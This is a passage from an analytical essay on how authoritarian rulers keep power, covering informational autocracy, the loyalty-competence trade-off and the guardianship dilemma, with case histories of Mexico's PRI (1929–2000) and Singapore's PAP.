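| Allegations of torturing political prisoners | 96% (1980s) | 74% |
| A first term that began with an election | 14% (1970s) | 56% |

The fall in killings is even steeper when leaders who faced civil wars or major insurgencies are excluded. Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who averaged nearly 1,500 killings a year, is among the exceptions. Guriev and Treisman think the true decline may be larger than their figures show, because human rights groups now report more of what happens. But they also argue that newer rulers hide their killings, which would make the decline look larger than it is. Concealment could hardly explain all of the fall in political prisoners, because a thousand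 prisoners are difficult to hide.

Their evidence that rulers conceal more than they used to is mostly examples. Francisco Franco of Spain had a special sentence, strangulation with press coverage, for people whose deaths he wanted to publicize. Recent rulers have instead charged opponents with disrupting traffic, stealing street art or illegal elk hunting. But this tactic is not new. Nicolae Ceauşescu, who ruled Romania harshly, told his security chief to arrest dissidents for embezzlement.

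The share of nondemocracies with an official ideology also fell, from 42% in 1983 to about 20% in the 1990s and 2000s. Most of the drop came from Marxist regimes, whose share fell from 28% to about 7%, so the end of the Soviet bloc explains much of it, even if rulers did not change how they think about control.

Guriev and Treisman counted words in speeches to the general public by seven overt dictators, five informational autocrats and six democratic leaders. Words connected with violence made up 1.41% of the dictators' speeches, 0.51% of the informational autocrats' and 0.65% of the democratic leaders'. Words about the economy made up 0.99% of the dictators' speeches, 2.28% of the informational autocrats' and 1.87% of the democratic leaders'. The informational autocrats do sound like democratic leaders, but the sample is small and Guriev and Treisman picked it by hand. The dictators include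 Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini, so some of the contrast may also be between the 1930s and the present.

### Able ministers and strong armies

The ruler in Guriev and Treisman's model buys silence, but he also needs people to work for him. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, modelled the danger that a capable subordinate poses because he can tell a promising plot from a hopeless one.

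Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak rulers hire mediocre but loyal ministers because they have the most reason to fear able ones. This lowers the quality of government. Suppose that plotters approach a minister, and that one plot in four would succeed. A mediocre minister cannot tell which one it is, so he stays loyal rather than face a three-in-four chance of execution. An able minister can wait for the plot that will work, and harsher punishment does not deter him because a ruler who has fallen cannot punish anyone.

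One of the two authors later called this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, studies the same problem by looking at the subordinate's alternatives. An able official who could expect a good post under the next ruler has less reason to take risks for the current one.

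Soldiers present a similar problem, because an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that the danger is smaller than it seems, because officers who overthrow a government then have to defeat its enemies themselves. A strong external threat therefore makes them more loyal.

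Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also betray a ruler by staying in barracks while a crowd removes him. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to fight for the old one. In Paine's model, such an army stays loyal only against radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime. A moderate opposition may therefore be more dangerous to a ruler than a revolutionary one, because his generals can imagine working for it.

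Security forces can also commit a ruler to violence he did not want. Guriev and Treisman report that security men who prefer open repression sometimes commit atrocities knowing that the public will blame their leader. Incompetence can also leave a ruler with the blame. After soldiers shot the Philippine opposition leader Benigno Aquino at Manila airport in 1983, President Ferdinand Marcos could not plausibly deny responsibility. The murder set off the protest movement that eventually split his army.

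### Rulers who return to force

Several of the rulers whom Guriev and Treisman classed as informational have since gone back to open repression. Turkey's government detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt, and Putin's Russia, perhaps their most prominent example, later also turned to open repression. It is therefore unclear whether informational autocracy is a lasting kind of regime or a stage that some rulers pass through while they are popular.

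Guriev and Treisman conceded in 2019 that informational autocracies can revert to overt dictatorship and that Turkey may have done so, but they argued that mass repression in these regimes is still tiny compared with that of past dictators. However, when they chose informational autocrats for their comparison of speeches, they required fewer than five political killings a year and no more than 100 political prisoners at the peak. If rulers are classed as informational because they repress little, their low repression is unsurprising. The figures also stop in 2015, before the Turkish detentions. Guriev and Treisman developed the general argument further in *Spin Dictators* (2022).

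A better reply is that, in the model, a ruler turns to force when persuasion no longer works. But this could explain away any case unless there are signs beforehand that persuasion was getting harder. Turkey had such signs, as its growth rate fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012 and the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49. This fits the model's prediction that a ruler who relies on censorship will shift spending towards censorship and propaganda when the economy weakens.

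Russia and Turkey both returned to force despite having large educated populations, which is harder to reconcile with Guriev and Treisman's view of the long run. *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020) argues that informational autocracy replaces overt violence once the informed elite is large enough, and gives way to democracy when that elite becomes too numerous to bribe or censor. Guriev and Treisman do allow that countries can slide backwards, especially if growth stalls.

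### What democratic forms save a ruler

Guriev and Treisman look for a benefit that only elections provide, since a ruler could share out spoils through an appointed council and learn what the provinces think through secret polls, both with less risk. They argue that a ruler who has already made himself popular can use an election to turn that popularity into legitimacy and to show his opponents that the public really is on his side. He then has less need for police to discourage them. On this account, he should want a fairly honest count, unlike the rulers in Simpser's theory, who cheat to look strong.

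Laws that guarantee free speech can make censorship less visible. Most people hold opinions the government does not mind, so they speak freely and assume others can too. In a 2014 BBC World Service poll, 26% of Russians said their media were free, compared with 24% of people in France. Elections may also make it safer to leave office. Among long-serving dictators who stepped down between 1946 and 2013, more than half of those who had taken power without an election faced exile, prison or death within a year, compared with about a third of those who had won one. Guriev and Treisman do not claim the elections caused the difference.

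Democratic forms do much less to reduce the cost of controlling the elite, who can see what lies behind them. In Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2017, university-educated people in nondemocracies approved of their leaders less than other citizens did, although they were more satisfied with their own lives. Where the press was least free, they were also up to 8 percentage points less likely than other citizens to believe it was free. The ruler still has to buy off or censor these people, and the economic growth he needs to look competent produces more of them.

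Rulers cannot use an election to hide a recession from workers who have lost their jobs. An election also does not make an able minister safer to employ, and the army can still decide to stay in its barracks.

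## The history of Mexico under the PRI, 1929–2000

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000. From 1934, every president served a single six-year term and then left, so an able subordinate never had to wait more than six years for another chance at the presidency. This mattered because a ruler has most to fear from able subordinates who see no lawful way to the top. According to *Why Dominant Parties Lose*, the party won every governorship until 1989 and held a majority in Congress until 1997.

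### A pact against one-man rule

The Mexican Revolution began as a revolt against Porfirio Díaz, who had ruled for more than thirty years, and the constitution of 1917 barred presidents from re-election. Álvaro Obregón, a former president, had the constitution changed so that he could return, and an assassin killed him in 1928. Plutarco Elías Calles, the outgoing president, then brought the country's warlords, local bosses and regional parties into one party. Magaloni's *Voting for Autocracy* describes it as a bargain that let politicians share the rewards of power while stopping any one man from taking them all. Obregón's murder helped to enforce the bargain, because later presidents knew that the rest of the party would treat an attempt to stay in office as the signal to rebel.

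Magaloni argues that elections under the PRI set the date on which a president had to leave office, whereas many scholars think the party kept them to look democratic. The outgoing president chose his successor, who then ran as the PRI's candidate and won. In 1987 President Miguel de la Madrid picked his budget minister, Carlos Salinas, whom most PRI members had never heard of, according to Texas Monthly's *How Do You Say Perestroika in Spanish*. Until then, no president had publicly explained such a choice. The presidential election was therefore a façade as a contest between candidates, but it did limit how long anyone could rule.

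Deputies and senators also could not serve consecutive terms, though the Inter-Parliamentary Union notes that they could stand again later. Politicians whom the party passed over could expect another vacancy soon. They also depended on the party leadership for every new post, since they could not build a career on the loyalty of voters in one district.

*Voting for Autocracy* expresses what a politician could expect from staying in the party as

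*P* × *N* × *O* − *C*.

A politician's expected gain from running with a party is *P* × *N* × *O* − *C*, where *P* is the chance that the party's candidate wins, *N* the chance of getting the nomination, *O* the value of the office and *C* the cost of campaigning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a governorship is worth 100 and that PRI candidates win 95% of the time. A politician with a one-in-five chance of the PRI nomination can expect 19 from staying, before campaign costs. An opposition party would nominate him at once, but if it has a 5% chance of winning, he can expect only 5 from leaving. He would do better to leave only if the opposition's chance rose above 19%. As long as politicians thought the PRI could not lose, few would leave, and without strong candidates the opposition had little chance of beating it.

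### Organised supporters and tolerated opponents

President Lázaro Cárdenas (1934–40) turned an alliance of bosses into a mass party. He organised workers into the Confederation of Mexican Workers and peasants into the National Confederation of Peasants, and won their loyalty with land reform and social legislation. The PRI rewarded politicians who could fill rallies, get voters to the polls and prevent unrest in their districts.

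The opposition was legal but very poor. Its largest party for most of the period was the National Action Party (PAN), founded in 1939 with business support. Greene (2007) reports in *Creating Competition* that opposition parties had only a handful of paid staff until the 1990s and could barely pay their basic bills. In most rural districts they ran no candidates. Fraud was most common in these districts, where the opposition had no one watching the ballot boxes, but Magaloni points out that it mostly enlarged majorities the PRI would have won anyway. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset still counted Mexico among the developing world's democracies.

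The PRI needed some opposition. Neither the left nor the right took part in the 1976 elections, which damaged the government's claim to legitimacy. To bring them back, the government passed an electoral reform in 1977 and eased repression. Much of the left gave up on revolution and joined a new, more moderate socialist party.

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the government massacred student protesters and hunted left-wing groups. The full extent of the torture and disappearances became known only after the PRI lost power. Greene quotes a summary of the PRI's usual order of tactics: "two carrots, then a stick".

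### Two explanations for the PRI's long rule

Magaloni starts her explanation with voters. The PRI handed out kitchen appliances, land titles and public jobs, and people who voted for the opposition risked losing such benefits. A poor voter might dislike the party and still decide that a small chance of changing the government was not worth the risk. Voters who wanted change were also split between the PAN on the right and parties on the left, so even a large protest vote could leave the PRI in first place.

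Land certification provides a test of whether fear of losing benefits kept voters loyal to the PRI. Between 1993 and 2007 the government gave certified titles to people whom officials had previously been able to threaten with losing their land. Castañeda Dower and Pfutze studied over 10,000 municipal elections and found that certification significantly raised turnout for the PRI's opponents. If gratitude had been the main motive, people who received titles from a PRI government should have become more loyal to it. However, the PRI lost the presidency halfway through the programme, so later recipients may have been grateful to a PAN government instead.

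Greene starts with politicians, using a formula much like Magaloni's but adding the satisfaction of working for a cause they believe in. In his account, ambitious people with moderate views join the ruling party because it has the money and the jobs. The opposition gets people who disagree so strongly with the government that they will accept poverty, defeat and possible repression. They then build parties too far to the left or right for most voters. The PRI could therefore win without much fraud, because it had already used public money, much of it from state-owned companies, to gain an unfair advantage.

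To test this, Greene and a team of interviewers surveyed party leaders and activists in 1999, collecting 1,470 responses. He matched each opposition member to the size of the state-owned sector in the year that person joined. In both the PAN and the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD), members who wanted to run for office held economic views further from the centre if they had joined when this sector was large. Among members who preferred to work inside the party organisation, he found no clear effect on economic views, though his model had predicted only a small one.

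The survey fits the theory but is far from conclusive. The state sector shrank continuously after 1983, so anything else that changed steadily over those years could have produced the same pattern. Greene controlled for national income, economic growth and repression, but his models explain only 10–12% of the variation in members' views, and the survey leaves out people who had left politics before 1999.

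The two explanations are compatible, and both help explain why, according to Greene, 43% of the voters with the lowest opinion of the PRI's economic record still planned to vote for it in 1994. They may have feared losing benefits or found the alternatives too extreme. The figure is evidence against the simpler view that the PRI lasted because Mexicans thought it governed well.

### The election of 1988

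A debt crisis in 1982 began more than twenty years of economic stagnation. De la Madrid responded by opening the economy to trade and selling state companies, and in 1987 several left-wing politicians quit the PRI. One of them, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the son of Lázaro, ran for president against Salinas in 1988. Magaloni's formula explains his challenge better than Greene's theory does, since his famous name gave him unusually good prospects outside the party. Greene's theory explains why outsiders could not build a party that attracted most voters, but Cárdenas came from inside the PRI.

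Mexicans voted on 6 July. The interior minister, Manuel Bartlett, chaired the commission that ran the election. Early returns from the capital put Salinas far behind, and then the count stopped. Officials said the computer system had failed. Cárdenas went to the interior ministry with Manuel Clouthier, the PAN's candidate, and Rosario Ibarra, a human rights activist standing for the far left. The Texas Observer (1988) reported that officials first refused to admit them, and that they later got in with a crowd.

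De la Madrid described the night of the 1988 election in a memoir that became news in Mexico in March 2004. *Ex-President in Mexico Casts New Light on Rigged 1988 Election* (Thompson, 2004) called the memoir the firmest confirmation yet of what many Mexicans already believed. De la Madrid wrote that when he heard the early results, he felt as if "a bucket of ice water had fallen on me", a line quoted in The Week's *Suspicion confirmed*. The PRI's president then declared victory without any official count, according to passages of Thompson's article on the blog Southerly Buster (2004). Salinas did not appear until the next day.

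*Crónica del día en que el Sistema se Cayó-Calló* (Molinar Horcasitas, 1988) is the political scientist Juan Molinar's account of the electoral commission on election night. Its title expresses the popular verdict through a pun on two Spanish verbs that sound alike: the system both "crashed" (*se cayó*) and "went silent" (*se calló*).

By Sunday the commission had announced only a small part of the results. The Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Vote Clouded by Slow Count* (1988) reported that it had sent back the first batch because the figures did not add up. Cárdenas had declared victory the night before. Clouthier told a rally of 75,000 people in Mexico City that the country should hold a referendum on whether to accept the official results, according to The Press' *Mexican election winner remains in doubt* (1988). He said there had been two elections, one when people voted and another when government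 "alchemists" worked on the results, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

The official result gave Salinas 50.7% of the vote, Cárdenas about 31% and Clouthier about 17%. Even on these figures, the PRI's presidential vote had fallen from 16.1 million in 1982 to 9.7 million. Magaloni has no doubt that the party committed fraud, but she thinks the available evidence cannot show whether Salinas would have lost an honest count. The party had a particular reason to want more than half the vote, because the newly elected Congress had to ratify the presidential result and a lower share would have left the PRI without a comfortable majority to do so alone.

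Three years later Congress ordered the ballots burned. The PAN joined the PRI in voting for this, although its own candidate had accused the government of fraud, which shows how hard it was to unite the opposition even over the election. The polling stations' tally sheets survived, and the political scientist Francisco Cantú has since tested them for alterations. The Nation's *Disputed Election Raises Tensions in Mexico* puts the number of Cárdenas supporters killed in the political violence in the hundreds. If that is right, the PRI's hold on power after 1988 depended on much more than patronage.

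### PRONASOL

When Salinas became president, many Mexicans believed he had stolen the election. In 1989 he launched the National Solidarity Programme (PRONASOL), which paid for projects that poor communities proposed, such as roads, clinics and water supplies. *The Political Logic of Poverty Relief*, by Diaz-Cayeros, Estévez and Magaloni, puts its average cost at 1.18% of national output a year.

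No fixed formula determined who got the money, and many Mexicans called the programme "PRInasol". In 1992 about 12% of the budget went to Michoacán, a fairly small state where the PRD was strong. Rocha Menocal gives this figure in *Less political and more pro-poor* and describes a study in which Juan Molinar and Jeffrey Weldon compared spending per head in Mexico's 31 states in 1990, taking into account poverty, party support and the dates of elections for governor. States loyal to the PRI got more than their poverty would justify. So did PRD strongholds with an election coming, while PAN strongholds got less. Molinar and Weldon thought this made sense because many PRD supporters had recently voted for the PRI and might return, whereas PAN voters had opposed it for years.

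The exact pattern of spending is uncertain because the data covered only 31 states, barely enough for the number of explanations being tested. *Voting for Autocracy* later used figures for more than 2,400 municipalities. Researchers still disagree about which voters a party should target. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues argue that a party should give jobs, cash and other benefits it can withdraw to its core voters, because their loyalty lasts only while the benefits continue and the party knows how little it has to give them. *Electoral Risk and Redistributive Politics in Mexico and the United States* finds that PRONASOL money also went to voters whose support was less certain. A party can do both, for instance by giving private benefits to loyal supporters and building roads in places it might lose.

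In the 1991 midterm elections the PRI won an estimated 61% of the vote and the PRD about 8%, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Political Reform in Mexico*. PRONASOL probably helped the PRI, but it cannot explain the whole result because the economy was also recovering. The programme helped the poor less than it helped the party. A senior finance official told Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues that when the next government tried to audit PRONASOL, it found that many projects in the programme's books were unfinished or had never existed.

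### The defeat of 2000

The peso collapsed in December 1994, weeks after Ernesto Zedillo of the PRI became president. The economic crisis that followed reduced support for the party, but a crisis alone does not explain its defeat in 2000, because it had survived the one that began in 1982. Greene argues that the PRI lost this time because it had fewer resources to win voters with. He told UT News' *With Close Look at Mexico, Government Professor Explains Why Powerful Parties Lose* (2007) that dominant parties lose when "they run out of chicken", meaning the benefits they hand out. State companies produced 22.3% of national output in 1983, when the PRI still had plenty of jobs and contracts to offer angry voters. By 2000 privatisation had reduced this share to 5.5%.

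As its illicit income fell, the PRI turned to private donors and then to public campaign funding, which it increasingly had to share with its rivals. Its share of campaign spending dropped from 72% in 1994 to 38% in 2000. More ambitious and moderate politicians now joined the opposition, which made the PAN and the PRD more attractive to centrist voters.

The PRI also lost control of the vote count. The Federal Electoral Institute, founded in 1990, replaced the commission that Bartlett had chaired, and a 1996 reform made it independent of the government. In the 1997 midterm elections the PRI lost its majority in the Chamber of Deputies, and Zedillo had to bargain with opposition parties to pass laws. PAN governors and deputies wanted money that did not depend on the president's goodwill. A law passed that December sent most of the former PRONASOL funds directly to states and municipalities,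 under rules that left the president much less discretion. By 1999 opposition parties governed municipalities with almost half of the country's municipal population.

In July 2000 the PAN's Vicente Fox won the presidency, and the PRI gave up power peacefully. In 1988 a minister could stop the count, and the opposition controlled no state government. By 2000 an independent institute ran the count and opponents governed several states and the capital, so the PRI would have found it harder to steal the election and to stay in power afterward. Leaving office was also less dangerous for the PRI than for many authoritarian parties. *Democratization and authoritarian party survival* recounts how it returned to the presidency after two terms in opposition.

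### How cheap the PRI's control was

PRONASOL spending, which helped the PRI recover from near defeat, amounted to 1.18% of national output, but this figure is a poor measure of how much the party's control harmed Mexico. It includes money that built useful roads and clinics, and leaves out patronage jobs, money taken from state companies and whatever Mexico lost by running those companies for political ends. It also leaves out the people the security forces killed. Mexico's history shows that a party can win for decades with little decisive fraud if it controls enough public money and its opponents are poor and divided.

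It is much harder to tell which part of the system mattered most. Privatisation, two economic crises, a party split and an independent electoral institute all came within about twenty years, and each made the others more damaging. Comparing countries helps clarify the role of public money. Greene (2010), in *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance*, used election results from several countries and found that dominant parties keep winning while they can use state resources for themselves, even in a bad economy, and lose when privatisation takes those resources away.

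No such comparison is available for the single presidential term. Magaloni calls Mexico unique in using elections to replace even the president, because in most other hegemonic-party regimes the same man stays in power for many years and elections fill only the lower offices. Some of those parties have also lasted for decades, so a party can last without regular turnover at the top, though turnover may have helped hold the PRI together.

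## The history of Singapore under the People's Action Party

Singapore gained self-government in 1959, and the People's Action Party (PAP) has won every general election since. *Explaining Elections in Singapore* (Oliver and Ostwald 2018) describes the elections since independence in 1965 as open to challengers and free of the fraud and threats of violence that many dominant parties in the region use. This makes Singapore a clearer example than Mexico of how long a party can stay in power while counting votes honestly, since it is hard to say how much the PRI owed to fraud, at least in 1988.

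### The defeat of the left

The PAP won in 1959 in alliance with a large left-wing movement of unions and student groups. The left broke away in 1961 and formed the Barisan Sosialis (Socialist Front), which had the mass following that the PAP lacked. In February 1963 British, Malayan and Singaporean security forces detained 130 left-wing figures, many of them Barisan leaders, in Operation Coldstore. At the election that September the Barisan still won 33.2% of the vote, against 46.9% for the PAP.

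Some historians think most of the detainees were communists or sympathisers who threatened the new electoral system. Others think the PAP wanted to get rid of its rivals. After further arrests the Barisan could no longer compete, and the PAP faced no serious challenge for nearly two decades. The votes in later elections may have been counted honestly, but the security forces had already removed the PAP's strongest opponent.

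### Team constituencies, boundaries and dates

By 1984 the opposition had won two seats and the PAP's vote had fallen. In 1988 the government turned several single-member districts into group representation constituencies (GRCs). In a GRC each party nominates a team of three to six candidates, and the team with the most votes wins all the seats. The government said it did this to guarantee ethnic minorities a place in parliament, since every team must include a minority candidate.

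Merging districts into a group representation constituency (GRC), where the winning party takes every seat, can deprive the opposition of seats. Suppose the opposition has 60% support in two districts and 40% in three others of the same size. It wins two seats if the districts vote separately but none if they form one GRC, because its combined share is 48%. If it instead had 60% support in three of the five districts, it would have 52% overall and win all five seats, so the rule can also hurt the PAP. In 2011 the Workers' Party, the strongest opposition party, took all five seats in Aljunied, the first GRC the PAP had ever lost.

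Small parties also struggle to find enough good candidates for a full team. The PAP can put a cabinet minister in each of its teams, which makes cautious voters think about what the country would lose if they chose the opposition.

A boundaries committee recommends new districts before elections. Oliver and Ostwald cite Netina Tan and Bernard Grofman, who saw a "suspicious" pattern in the single-member districts that the committee created inside or beside group representation constituency (GRC) strongholds before the 2011 and 2015 elections. Oliver and Ostwald's own tests found no statistically significant link between the PAP's vote share and district size, unequal numbers of voters or new boundaries. But tests of vote share cannot detect the main effects of these factors, which are on who stands and how votes turn into seats.

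The prime minister chooses the election date within a five-year limit, and campaigns are short. In 2015 the president dissolved parliament on 25 August and Singapore voted on 11 September, 17 days later.

| Election | PAP share of votes | PAP elected seats | PAP share of seats | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 60.1% | 81 of 87 | 93.1% | 33.0 |
| 2015 | 69.9% | 83 of 89 | 93.3% | 23.4 |
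| 2020 | 61.2% | 83 of 93 | 89.2% | 28.0 |
| 2025 | 65.6% | 87 of 97 | 89.7% | 24.1 |

The gap between the PAP's share of seats and its share of votes is a poor measure of manipulation. A party with 60% support in every district would win every seat under any system that gives each district to the leading party. The gap was widest in 2011, when the PAP did worst, because it lost many votes but few districts. The vote shares also leave out districts where nobody opposed the PAP. In 2025 it won five seats unopposed, and without them the gap would be 23.6 points.

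The election of May 2025 was Lawrence Wong's first as prime minister. The PAP's vote share rose by 4.3 percentage points. The Workers' Party's rose by 3.8 points to 15.0% nationally, although it fielded only 26 candidates. It kept its ten elected members, the most the opposition has had since before independence, according to the Lowy Institute. In Tampines, a group representation constituency (GRC), it won 47.4% of the vote and no seats. Two of its defeated candidates still entered parliament, under a scheme that gives seats with limited powers to the losing candidates who did best.

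### Newspapers and lawsuits

In May 1971 the government detained four senior executives of the Chinese-language newspaper *Nanyang Siang Pau* and withdrew the licence of the *Singapore Herald*. A third paper, the *Eastern Sun*, closed after the government accused it of taking communist money. George (2005), in *Calibrated coercion and the maintenance of hegemony in Singapore*, argues that the PAP won this fight but learned how damaging such victories were. Students and other educated Singaporeans raised money to save the *Herald*, and some foreign businessmen worried about arbitrary interference in private companies.

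A new press law in 1974 kept the licensing system but also required newspaper companies to sell shares to the public and to create management shares, which carried 200 times the votes of ordinary ones. The management shares went to banks and establishment figures approved by the government. From 1977 no ordinary shareholder could own more than 3% of a newspaper company. These rules prevented rich families from running critical newspapers and let the government influence the choice of editors without owning the papers or arresting anyone. According to George, readers came to blame the newspapers for timid reporting, whereas in 1971 they had blamed the government.

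George calls the government's approach "calibrated coercion". It uses as little force as it needs, targets the few people who organise dissent, and prefers financial pressure to prison. In JMSC's *Bringing the buzz back to business news* (2013), he also names civil defamation suits as one of the government's tools. Damages can bankrupt a politician, and a bankrupt cannot sit in parliament. J. B. Jeyaretnam, whose by-election victory for the Workers' Party in 1981 ended the PAP's monopoly of seats, lost a later seat this way in 2001.

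The government still prosecutes people when it thinks it has to. The opposition leader Chee Soon Juan deliberately broke the rules on public speaking, refused to pay the fine and went to prison. The police made no show of force at his talks, which gave the public less to be angry about. The government later relaxed some of the rules.

George found no proof that the PAP's leaders planned all this, but he quotes a revealing remark by Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. In 1998 the Malaysian police arrested the politician Anwar Ibrahim under a security law and a senior officer beat him, which set off large protests. Lee's criticism was that the case should have been "a straight-forward criminal charge".

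### Housing, local services and recruitment

More than 80% of Singapore's people live in public housing. Since 1988, elected members of parliament have headed the town councils that maintain the housing estates. Lee told voters that year, "Your personal well-being will be at stake when you choose your MP." A foundation that the PAP set up also runs about 60% of the country's kindergartens.

Oliver and Ostwald report that many Singaporeans believe estates that support the PAP have better access to government-funded upgrading, but not how closely upgrading has followed the vote. Dan Slater, in ASEAN News Today's *Was This Singapore's Final Authoritarian Election?*, describes the potential "collective punishment" of districts that swing to the opposition. Unlike a PRI threat to a farmer's land title, this pressure falls on whole neighbourhoods, so officials do not need to know how any individual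 voted. The belief can influence voters even if officials seldom punish districts in this way.

The PAP recruits candidates who have already done well in other careers, and its close links with the civil service help it find them. A speaker for the party, quoted by ZNetwork, said that "we even co-opt those who disagree with us on certain policies", as long as they share the party's core values. New recruits can enter parliament on a minister's team without winning a district by themselves.

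The PAP has less to fear from able subordinates than many rulers do, partly because it plans leadership changes years ahead. Singapore has had only four prime ministers, and an ambitious recruit can hope to rise without breaking with the party. The government also replaces the heads of the armed forces every few years, before they can build a following.

### Why voters keep choosing the PAP

Performance legitimacy, the acceptance of a government because it delivers prosperity, order or services, is the obvious explanation for the PAP's success, since Singapore is one of the world's richest countries. Oliver and Ostwald argue more specifically that Singaporeans mostly agree about what they want from a government and choose the party they think most able to deliver it. In a 2015 survey, 93% of respondents called the PAP credible, compared with 71% for the Workers' Party and 46% for the Singapore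 Democratic Party. In another survey that year, by the political scientist Bridget Welsh, 71% said their main consideration was the party, its leaders or the candidate, while only 10% named government benefits and 2% named fear of voting against the government.

The PAP usually faces one opponent in each district, but the opposing party varies by district. Oliver and Ostwald used this variation to compare the PAP's results against more and less credible opponents in the 2011 and 2015 elections. They took the credibility ratings from surveys conducted after the previous election, so that the result could not influence the ratings. When the PAP's lead in credibility was one standard deviation larger, its vote was about 3 points higher. Having incumbents on the ballot added between 6.5 and 10.1 points. Differences in policy had no clear effect.

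This is good evidence about why the PAP does better in some districts than in others, but weaker evidence about why it wins nationally, since 3 points is small beside a lead of 20 points or more over all its opponents combined. The PAP also affects how credible its opponents look, because it gets the first choice of able candidates and supervises the newspapers. Oliver and Ostwald accept part of this objection. They argue that over several decades the PAP used schools, housing and national service to make voters judge parties by performance, where it has the advantage.

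Jothie Rajah's book *Authoritarian Rule of Law* (2012) puts more weight on legal restraint. She argues that the government has restricted dissent through properly enacted laws, which lets it claim to respect the rule of law. George thinks the PAP's dominance requires coercion but also depends on sound economic policy and a persuasive national ideology. Welsh's finding that only 2% of voters acted mainly from fear is compatible with his view, because calibrated coercion works best when most people hardly notice it. Some frightened voters may also have given a different reason. A small group of Singaporeans doubt that the ballot is secret and vote for the PAP even though they prefer the opposition.

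Lee Morgenbesser argues in Griffith University's *The autocratic mandate* that elections give the PAP legitimacy, because a victory lets it claim a mandate for its policies. He thinks unfair competition does little to weaken that legitimacy, since most citizens judge the party by its performance, governance and values. But from 1991 until the mid-2000s opposition parties deliberately contested fewer than half the seats, hoping voters would feel freer to support them if a PAP government was already certain. Many Singaporeans therefore had no chance to vote, and this did the PAP no obvious harm. In 2001 it won 75.3% of the votes cast, according to The Diplomat (2015). Elections seem to have confirmed the PAP's popularity more than they created it.

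Morgenbesser's *Behind the Facade* argues that elections also help rulers collect information, and there is better evidence for this function. After its poor result in 2011, the PAP introduced new spending programmes and limited immigration, which voters had complained about. A ruler who wanted only a show of support would have had no reason to make these changes.

### The party's defence and its critics

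PAP leaders have long told Singaporeans that their country needs a strong government because it is small, has a history of ethnic riots, and was expelled from Malaysia in 1965. A speaker quoted by ZNetwork added that Singapore has too little political talent to divide between two equal parties. The Singaporean magazine Jom discusses the related claim that long-term policymaking requires one dominant party. Lee Kuan Yew defended the press law by saying that a wealthy owner should not decide what voters read every day.

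The argument about talent is partly circular, because the PAP's recruitment is one reason the opposition has so few experienced people. By 2011 the Workers' Party was recruiting candidates with comparable credentials. The argument about long-term policy is stronger, since a party that expects to be governing in twenty years will have to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. But Mexico's PRI also expected to stay in power, and it still led the country into the debt crisis of 1982.

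Scholars disagree about whether Singapore is authoritarian. *The People's Action Party and political liberalization in Singapore* calls it a stable one-party dominant state and notes that the PAP gained its advantages "within legal means". Rahim (2015), in *Fear, smear and the paradox of authoritarian politics in Singapore*, considers the government more authoritarian than democratic because elections are so heavily stacked. Slater called the 2015 result "a genuine electoral landslide" but not a democratic one.

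Those who disagree about whether Singapore is a democracy agree on most of the facts. They differ on whether democracy requires a reasonably level playing field or only an open ballot and an honest count. The legality of the PAP's actions does not settle the question, because the party has controlled parliament, and therefore the law, throughout its rule. If democracy requires a level playing field, as Levitsky and Way hold, Singapore is not a democracy.

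It is harder to say whether Singapore's elections are a façade. The government does not bar the main opposition parties, they campaign in public, and the results reflect the votes. None of Levitsky and Way's signs of a noncompetitive election is clearly present today. But the Workers' Party contested only 26 of 97 seats, so it was competing for a place in parliament and not yet trying to form a government.

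### Could the PAP afford fair elections?

Slater and Wong (2012) argue in *Conceding and Thriving* that strong ruling parties can gain from making elections fair. Unlike generals, who must give up office when they accept democracy, a party can hold a fair election and win it. Before a party will do this, it must be strong enough to expect victory, and it must have suffered a shock, such as a bad election, an economic crisis, mass protests or the loss of a foreign patron, that shows its power has passed its peak. Its leaders must also decide that reform will keep them in power longer than repression would.

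Slater and Wong call the best moment for reform the "bittersweet spot", when a party has begun to decline but is still far ahead of its rivals. If it waits too long, it can only accept defeat or use force. Their main examples are the Kuomintang in Taiwan, the ruling party in South Korea and Golkar in Indonesia. Golkar was by far the weakest of the three, but it still joined every coalition government from 1999 until they wrote.

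In 2012 Slater and Wong thought the PAP was in the ideal position to follow them. It had just recorded its worst election result since independence and lost a GRC. Its candidate for president had won by less than 0.5% of the vote. The PAP changed its policies but kept the electoral system, and in 2015 its vote rose by almost ten points. The death of Lee Kuan Yew and the fiftieth anniversary of independence that year probably helped. Slater then urged the party to make the 2015 election its last authoritarian one.

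The PAP received a second warning in 2020, when its share of seats was its lowest since independence, although many people had expected voters to seek safety with the government during the pandemic (Oliver and Ostwald 2020). Oliver and Ostwald found little desire for a different government, however, and expected small corrections rather than major steps towards democracy. Their forecast has been more accurate than the hopes for reform. In *From Development to Democracy*, Slater and Wong later listed Singapore among the places where resistance to democratic reform had proved intractable.

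Slater and Wong presented their argument as probabilistic, and asked in 2012 whether the shock was strong enough. But if every PAP recovery means that the last shock was too weak, Singapore can never count against the theory. The theory needs to specify beforehand how large a shock must be. Singapore's record since 2011 does show that a strong party can receive a clear warning and still keep the rules as they are. The PAP won back voters with new policies, and it did not face the broad protest movements that challenged the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia.

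Fairer rules could also weaken the PAP without removing it from office. If seats had been proportional to votes in 2025, the party would have won about 64 of the 97, a comfortable majority but one seat short of the two-thirds it needs to amend most of the constitution alone. The actual loss might be smaller, because fair elections do not require seats to be proportional to votes.

Waiting to democratise has risks too, as Slater points out. Malaysia's ruling coalition won over 90% of the seats in 2004 but less than half the votes in 2013. In *Democratising Singapore's Developmental State*, he says the PAP would surely remain dominant under full democracy. It might lose voters who now support it out of caution, but it might also win back people who vote for the opposition only because they are sure the PAP will govern anyway.

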